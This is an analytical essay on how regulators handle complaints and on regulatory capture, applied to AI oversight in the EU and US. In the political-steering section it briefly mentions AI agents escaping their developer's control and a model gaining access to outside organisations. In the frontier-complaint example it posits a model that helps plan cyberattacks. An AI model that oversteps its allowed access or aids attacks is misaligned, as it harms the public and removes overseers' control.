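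A petitioner can demand an answer but usually cannot get a court to review whether the agency's reasons were good. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), a federal appeals court applied *Heckler* and refused to review NHTSA's denial of a petition about Ford vehicles.

### When a regulator does not answer

Under Article 78(2) of the GDPR, complainants can sue an authority that does not handle their complaint or does not update them within three months. A short progress letter can satisfy the duty to update them, but it does not excuse an authority that never decides. *The right to lodge a data protection complaint* (González Fuster, Ausloos and colleagues, 2022) found that authorities gave complainants little idea of what to expect and that it was unclear when complainants could sue, which makes the remedy hard to use.

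Austrian law gives the data protection authority six months to decide, but Max Schrems says he has never seen it meet this deadline. According to noyb, even a simple case about a cookie banner can take three years, and an appeal in court can take several more.

Different rules apply to the European Commission, and therefore to the AI Office. Someone who thinks the Commission has unlawfully failed to act can formally call on it to act. If it takes no position within two months, they have another two months to bring an action for failure to act before the EU courts. But a private person can use this action only to obtain a decision that the Commission owed to them. A competition complainant can use it to get a formal rejection and then challenge that. A user who complains to the AI Office about a chatbot has a much weaker case, because the AI Act does not entitle complainants to a decision.

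That user could turn to the European Ombudsman, who examines poor administration by EU institutions. Any EU citizen, EU resident or organisation registered in the EU can complain free of charge. The Ombudsman can criticise unexplained silence and recommend a reply but cannot order one. Public criticism can still change what an institution does. After the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about how the Commission monitored Ireland's enforcement of the GDPR, the Ombudsman looked into it, and the Commission agreed in 2023 to check every two months how national authorities were progressing with large cross-border cases.

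In the United States, people can ask a court to order an agency to take a step the law requires. They could sue NHTSA if it missed its 120-day deadline for deciding a petition, but the agency could comply by denying the petition. The FTC has no such deadline for acting on complaints.

### The cost of explaining and defending decisions

Suppose an authority rejects 3,000 complaints a year, spends half a staff-day explaining each rejection, and has to defend 2% of the rejections in court, at 15 staff-days each. The explanations take 1,500 staff-days and the 60 court cases take 900, for a total of 2,400. If an own-initiative investigation takes 400 staff-days, the authority could have carried out six more.

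In this invented example, giving reasons takes most of the time, so standard explanations for common types of complaint would save more time than a limit on lawsuits. Some lawsuits also save work later. For example, the SCHUFA ruling settled how long credit agencies may keep information about discharged debts, so authorities no longer have to argue about it in every new complaint.

Complaints about frontier models, the most advanced ones, would probably be fewer but harder to answer. If the AI Office rejected 40 a year, spent five days explaining each rejection and had to defend half of them in court for 30 days each, it would need 800 staff-days, or about four full-time employees, which would be affordable. If chatbots helped people file 4,000 such complaints, the explanations alone would take 20,000 staff-days. A strong duty to answer would therefore need an entry requirement for complaints,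 such as a test result that the office can reproduce.

### A safety complaint about a frontier model

A safety organisation might get a newly released model to help plan a cyberattack in nine out of ten attempts, and suspect that the developer never tested the model for this.

| The regulator's duty | What the organisation could demand | How the regulator could still disappoint it |
|---|---|---|
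| None | Nothing | By ignoring the complaint |
| To reply | Confirmation that the complaint has arrived | By promising to keep the matter under review |
| To give reasons | An explanation that addresses its test results | By showing that other cases are more urgent |
| To decide by a deadline | A ruling on whether the developer broke the law | By rejecting a difficult complaint in haste, or deciding too late |
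| To sanction | A penalty if the regulator finds a breach | By avoiding a finding of breach |

At present, the organisation could demand none of these from the AI Office, because it is not a downstream provider. The GDPR would not help either, since the complaint is not about anyone's personal data. If the organisation alleged to the FTC that the developer had misled customers about safety, the FTC would have no obligations to it. California's attorney general would not have to explain a decision not to sue under SB 53.

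A right like the defect petition would have required California to respond to the Midas Project's first allegation against OpenAI within 120 days and to publish its reasons. The state would have had to say whether it accepted OpenAI's reading of the company's own framework. Other developers would then have known how California interpreted such promises, even if it took no further action.

The GDPR's 15-month deadline would be too long for many safety complaints. OpenAI made three major releases in about four months in 2026, and at that pace it would make about 11 more in 15 months. A regulator would need to decide much sooner whether to investigate or take emergency measures, even if it took longer to rule on a breach. The AI Office must already answer national authorities within four months. EU legislators could require it to do the same for safety organisations that have reproducible evidence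 about a model.

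## Who can steer each trigger

A legal deadline can make a regulator answer a complaint, but the regulator may still favor the accused company or a politician. Such capture is hard to prove because a regulator can also have good reasons to be lenient. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that a rule that matches one group's wishes is not in itself evidence of capture (cited in Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). Someone who alleges capture should also show how the group influenced the decision and what the public lost.

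### How a regulator comes to serve the wrong interest

The economist George Stigler founded the modern theory of capture in 1971. According to *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*, he saw the power of the state as a "potential resource or threat to every industry". Companies therefore have a reason to try to control that power, and they can do so without bribing anyone.

A regulator that depends on companies for data and cooperation may come to see problems as they do, which is one way a regulator can be captured. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely, and AI development meets them all: rapid innovation, a regulator that knows less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few companies.

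Staff who move between regulators and companies can also influence investigations. An official who hopes to work for a developer may avoid offending it, and one who used to work there may sympathise with it. But former employees also know where to look for problems, and not all of them left on good terms. In November 2026 Ireland named Sinéad McSweeney, a former Twitter executive, as its next online safety commissioner. McSweeney had taken Twitter to court and settled the case in 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Former Twitter executive to become State’s next online safety commissioner* (2026). Reiss (2012) argues that close ties between regulators and industry can help or harm the public, and that researchers should find out when each happens.

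Whoever controls a regulator's budget can also weaken the regulator. In February 2025, cuts led by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency removed some of the few people who oversaw self-driving cars at NHTSA, the US road safety agency. NHTSA was investigating Musk's company Tesla at the time. Musk had a clear conflict of interest, but the cuts affected recently hired staff across the government, so they do not show that he was protecting Tesla.

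Politicians can change enforcement without changing the law. By 1982, under President Reagan, the US Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement of the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27% of its 1977 peak. After a public backlash, it rose to 30% above that peak by 1984.

Groups other than developers might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to lawyers, teachers, doctors and others whose income AI threatens. They could press a regulator to keep useful products off the market.

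### Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement game

The figures on the Clean Water Act come from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book about how regulators can cooperate with companies without serving them. The book builds on a model by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a firm has to reduce its sulphur pollution. The firm can pursue the aim of the rules or evade them, and the regulator can be flexible about details or insist on every rule.

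| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed, at a cost to the firm of $2 million | 125 tons removed, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, $1 million | 75 tons removed, $3 million |

If the regulator and the firm meet only once, the firm saves money by evading and the regulator gets 25 more tons removed by being strict, whatever the other does. So the firm evades and the regulator is strict, which removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. If they expect to keep meeting, the regulator can start out flexible, turn strict when the firm evades, and relent when it complies again. A firm that cares enough about future costs will then cooperate.

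This kind of cooperation depends on long relationships. A study of 96 Australian agencies found that they cooperated more with companies when they supervised few of them, sent the same inspectors back and had many staff from the industry. Regulatory capture is also more likely under these conditions. A regulator of frontier AI will supervise only a few developers and will probably have to recruit from them.

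In the model, a captured regulator counts the firm's costs as well as the public's benefits. If removing 25 tons is worth $1 million to the public, being strict with an evading firm brings the public that $1 million but costs the firm an extra $2 million. A regulator that gives a dollar of the firm's costs more than half the weight of a dollar of public benefit will let the firm evade.

A regulator's sympathy for a firm can also do good, because it makes the regulator less likely to harass the firm when it complies. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore distinguish three forms of capture.

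| Form of capture | What changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | The two sides used to cooperate, but now the firm evades and the regulator tolerates it | The firm saves $1 million and the public loses 50 tons |
| Zero-sum | The two sides used to fight, but now the firm evades and the regulator tolerates it | The firm saves $2 million and the public loses 25 tons |
| Efficient | The two sides used to fight, but now they cooperate | The firm saves $1 million and the public gains 25 tons |

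Ayres and Braithwaite propose "tripartism" to prevent the harmful forms of regulatory capture. A public interest group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. If a captured regulator tolerated evasion, the group could go to court itself.

If civil society groups could also trigger an investigation, a company would have to win over the groups as well as the regulator. Suppose winning over each one costs $400,000, and capture would save the company $1 million. Capturing the regulator alone would be profitable, but capturing two groups as well would bring the cost to $1.2 million, more than the company would save. A group's members could also replace leaders the company had won over, or leave and form a new group.

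#### When the groups go wrong

A company may still capture every group if there are only one or two and they are easy to win over. Other interests can also capture a group. For example, a group's leader who wants a career in politics may put a political party's needs ahead of the members'.

Ayres and Braithwaite worry more about zealous groups, which attack companies that are complying. Groups may be zealous because conflict can attract members and donations, or because they cannot see what a company is doing. In the game, strictness removes more pollution whether the company complies or evades, so a group that cannot tell which the company is doing will always choose to fight. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that access to information would make groups more moderate.

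The evidence for tripartism is thin. Scholz studied workplace safety in 34 American states and found that enforcement worked less well where workers filed more complaints. But workers may complain more because enforcement is failing, and a right to complain is much weaker than the three powers. Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as "purely theoretical" in *Tripartism* (1991), an article that preceded the book. A critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underestimated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence.

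No outside group has all three powers over AI developers. In data protection cases, noyb can challenge decisions in court but cannot take part when the authorities negotiate with each other. The evaluator METR sees material that other outsiders do not, but only with the developer's consent.

### Is Ireland's authority captured?

Critics have long accused Ireland's Data Protection Commission of being too close to the American technology companies it supervises. The Irish government has a motive to want leniency, because these companies bring the country jobs and tax revenue. The government also funds the commission and appoints its commissioners. In 2025 it appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp. These facts are reasons for suspicion, but they don't show that anyone influenced a decision.

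The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, examined the Irish authority's decisions in EU cases. According to its *5 years* (2023), other European authorities had overruled 67% of them by majority vote and demanded tougher action. ICCL found no other national authority with such a record.

The percentage rests on so few cases that it can indicate a pattern but not its exact size. ICCL first published a figure of 75% and corrected it after the European Data Protection Board reclassified a single decision. A change from six out of eight to six out of nine would explain the correction. The Irish Times (2023) reported that the original figure would have been 88% without three decisions from January 2023.

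ICCL also found that the authority closed 83% of cross-border complaints through amicable settlements. According to Seynaeve, in *GDPR poorly enforced against ‘Big Tech’, says Irish association*, the Board's guidelines advise against these for repeated offences or cases that affect many people. The 83% figure covers two kinds of settlement. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, a settlement is cooperation if the company then changes its practice, but the regulator is tolerating evasion if the company satisfies only the person who complained and carries on as before.

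In an earlier report, from 2021, ICCL said that 98% of 164 major EU cases led by Ireland were unresolved. Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner at the Irish authority, called the report's statistics inaccurate and said that the authority had resolved more than 600 of over 1,200 cross-border complaints, according to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*. Both counts could be right, since Doyle was counting a much larger set of complaints. But by May 2021 Ireland had sent other authorities only four draft decisions, while Spain had sent 41 with a smaller budget.

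Doyle wanted a peer review of statistics across the EU. ICCL wanted an independent review of the Irish authority itself, and says the Irish government resisted one. Such a review could have examined internal files, which would be better evidence of regulatory capture than either side's totals.

#### The later fines

By April 2026 the authority had imposed €4.04 billion in fines, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*. Technology platforms were fined nearly all of that amount. The next table divides the platform fines by how each inquiry formally began.

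| Formal start of the inquiry | Total fines | Share | Largest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority's own initiative | €3.33 billion | 83% | Meta's data transfers (€1.2 billion), TikTok's transfers to China (€530 million) |
| A complaint | €0.71 billion | 17% | Meta's advertising (€390 million), LinkedIn (€310 million) |

The authority showed less initiative than the first row suggests. Its €1.2 billion fine on Meta followed years of litigation by Max Schrems, and moving that fine to the second row would reduce the own-initiative share to 53%. About €360 million more in fines concerned security failures that Meta and Twitter had reported themselves.

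The Board also forced the authority to impose or increase several of the largest fines, including those on Meta's advertising and data transfers. The TikTok decision of 2025 is better evidence of independence, because other authorities raised no objections to the Irish draft, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited*. A regulator that simply served the companies would be unlikely to start that case and propose such a fine.

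Slow investigations remain a problem, whoever starts them. In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission fined Google more than €400 million in a case related to complaints from as far back as 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026). Two months later it fined the company behind Tinder €11 million in an inquiry it had opened on its own initiative in January 2020 (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

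Companies had paid barely €20 million of about €4.5 billion in Irish fines by September 2026, or less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Under Irish law, a company does not have to pay until a court confirms the fine, and an appeal can delay confirmation for years, so the low share paid isn't evidence of a lenient regulator.

The record supports the charge that the authority was slow and, in several early cases, too lenient. Capture is one possible cause, but caution, inexperience or honest disagreement about the law could have led to the same decisions. The Board's role supports part of Ayres and Braithwaite's argument, because other authorities could see the Irish drafts and outvote Ireland, and they used both powers to change the results. However, those authorities were also regulators, so this doesn't show how well public interest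 groups would use such powers.

### Rivals and customers who complain

Brave makes a web browser that blocks advertising trackers, so it stood to gain if Google had to change its advertising business. In September 2018 Brave complained about how Google's advertising auctions shared personal data. The Irish authority opened an inquiry the next year, partly because of that complaint, according to *Google is facing its first GDPR probe from Irish privacy regulators*. Brave's policy chief, Johnny Ryan, later joined ICCL and co-wrote its 2021 report on the authority's delays.

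Brave's commercial interest does not make its complaint false. The auctions affected almost everyone who used the web, and Brave had the expertise to explain them. Wansley (2015) argues in *Virtuous Capture* that empowering profit-seeking groups can serve the public. A rival may even be harder to capture than a regulator, since the accused company would have to offer the rival more than the rival could gain from the complaint.

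The danger is that rivals report breaches selectively. A rival will ignore a harmful practice it also follows, and may report a trivial breach just before a competitor's product launch. The AI Office can reduce this danger by investigating the reported practice at other developers, including the one that complained.

A business customer that builds on a developer's model could complain about poor documentation, then withdraw the complaint in return for a discount, leaving other customers no better off. The False Claims Act guards against similar deals by requiring the government's consent before a relator drops a suit. For AI complaints, the regulator could instead continue the case after the complainant withdraws.

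Investors can profit from a complaint too. In a later paper, Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, documents how activist short sellers use the SEC's whistleblower programme, according to PLI. Short sellers make money when a company's share price falls, so they may profit from publicising an accusation as well as from a whistleblower award. This gives them good reason to look for real fraud, but also to exaggerate a weak accusation.

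### Who pays the campaigners

A funder can influence a campaigning organisation without instructing it. If grants are available for work on one risk but not another, the organisation will tend to complain about the first.

Much of the money for AI safety work comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. When OpenAI subpoenaed its critics, it suspected that Musk was funding them.

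The investment is documented, but the claim that safety groups serve Anthropic's interests is a suspicion. Critics could test it by checking whether groups with this funding treat Anthropic more gently than other developers for the same conduct. Disclosing funding would make this comparison possible, though it wouldn't show why a group chose a particular target.

### Lawyers who sort the tips

Insiders' reports can also pass through a small group of private intermediaries. The SEC received nearly 50 whistleblower tips a working day in 2021 and had only a few dozen people to sort them, according to the University of Kansas School of Law's *Study shows whistleblower programs marred by cronyism, mismanagement, secrecy* (2022).

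Platt used freedom of information requests to find out whose tips succeeded at the SEC and at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which runs a similar programme. The final version of *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, published in 2023, reports that people with lawyers appeared to do much better than people without them, that lawyers who had filed tips before did better than newcomers, and that former SEC lawyers did better than almost everyone else.

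Platt (2022) asks in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* whether a small group of well-connected lawyers has captured the SEC's programme. Platt concludes that the two agencies have in effect delegated the sorting of tips to private lawyers, who have earned hundreds of millions of dollars in fees with almost no public oversight.

The data do not show why former SEC lawyers succeed. Old colleagues may favour them, but the lawyers may also choose stronger cases and know what evidence the agency needs. A fair test would compare tips of equal quality from different lawyers, which outsiders cannot do while the tips are secret. Whistleblower Network News, a news site that covers whistleblowers, disputed Platt's findings.

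Even if the lawyers deserve their success, they influence which wrongdoing the agency hears about. Lawyers who work for a share of an award will prefer cases with large penalties, so an insider with evidence of a dangerous breach that carries a small penalty may not find a lawyer. The Justice Department's preference for qui tam suits from experienced law firms raises a similar concern. An agency could check how well it sorts tips by having staff read a random sample of those from people without lawyers.

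### Prosecutors and politicians

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 American states. Elections make attorneys general answerable to the public, but also reward them for choosing popular targets. Action against harm to children attracts support from both parties, as the joint letter from 44 attorneys general to AI companies showed. Attorneys general have less to gain politically from investigating a skipped safety test, because it has no victims who can speak publicly.

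Federal agencies and the European Commission face political pressure of other kinds. The next table separates what is known about four cases from what critics suspect.

| Decision | What is on record | What remains suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Bailey objected that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism | That Bailey acted to please Trump |
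| In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews | The FTC cited Trump's plan for AI, and had adopted the order by a 3–2 party-line vote under President Biden | That the FTC would have kept the order without the plan |
| In November 2026 California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI | The state sued only OpenAI, although an Anthropic model had also gained access to outside organisations | That politics determined the choice of defendant |
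| In September 2025 the European Commission delayed a fine on Google over advertising technology | Its trade commissioner reportedly objected during a tariff dispute with the United States, and a €2.95 billion fine followed within days | That American pressure reduced the fine |

Missouri's demand is the clearest case of political steering. Bailey presented it as consumer protection, but it was about how chatbots treated a politician from his own party. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, whereas consumer law normally deals with false claims about products.

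The Rytr case is less clear because the FTC's two Republican members had voted against the order in 2024, before Trump's plan existed, and might have cancelled it anyway. But Trump dismissed the agency's Democratic members in March 2025, leaving no one on the commission to defend the order. The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, so political direction has not protected every developer.

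In California, Bonta had a good legal reason to start with OpenAI, which had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. The timing also does not suggest a simple bid for votes, since he announced the investigation before the state election of 3 November but sued almost two weeks after it. A political motive is possible, as in almost any case brought by an elected official, but the public evidence for it is weak.

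### How AI companies influence policy

A company that can't steer individual cases may still influence the laws that decide who can start them. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
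|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |

These numbers measure what informed people believe about the companies' influence, not the influence itself. An expert may know about an undocumented private meeting, but may also repeat what others in the field say. The study is most useful as a list of channels for other researchers to measure.

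Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence.

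Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture officials through information. The finding doesn't cover private meetings, campaign donations or company-funded research, and it doesn't show whose evidence officials believed. The study also reviews earlier research on other subjects, which found that businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters did.

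Companies' political spending is better documented than its effects. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. The leading developers were funding opposing sides, so a law that suits one may not suit the others.

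The EU's AI Act gives the public no right to complain about general-purpose models, an omission most developers would probably welcome. To show that developers secured this omission through regulatory capture, critics would need evidence from the negotiations, such as a draft that included the right and a record of who had it removed.
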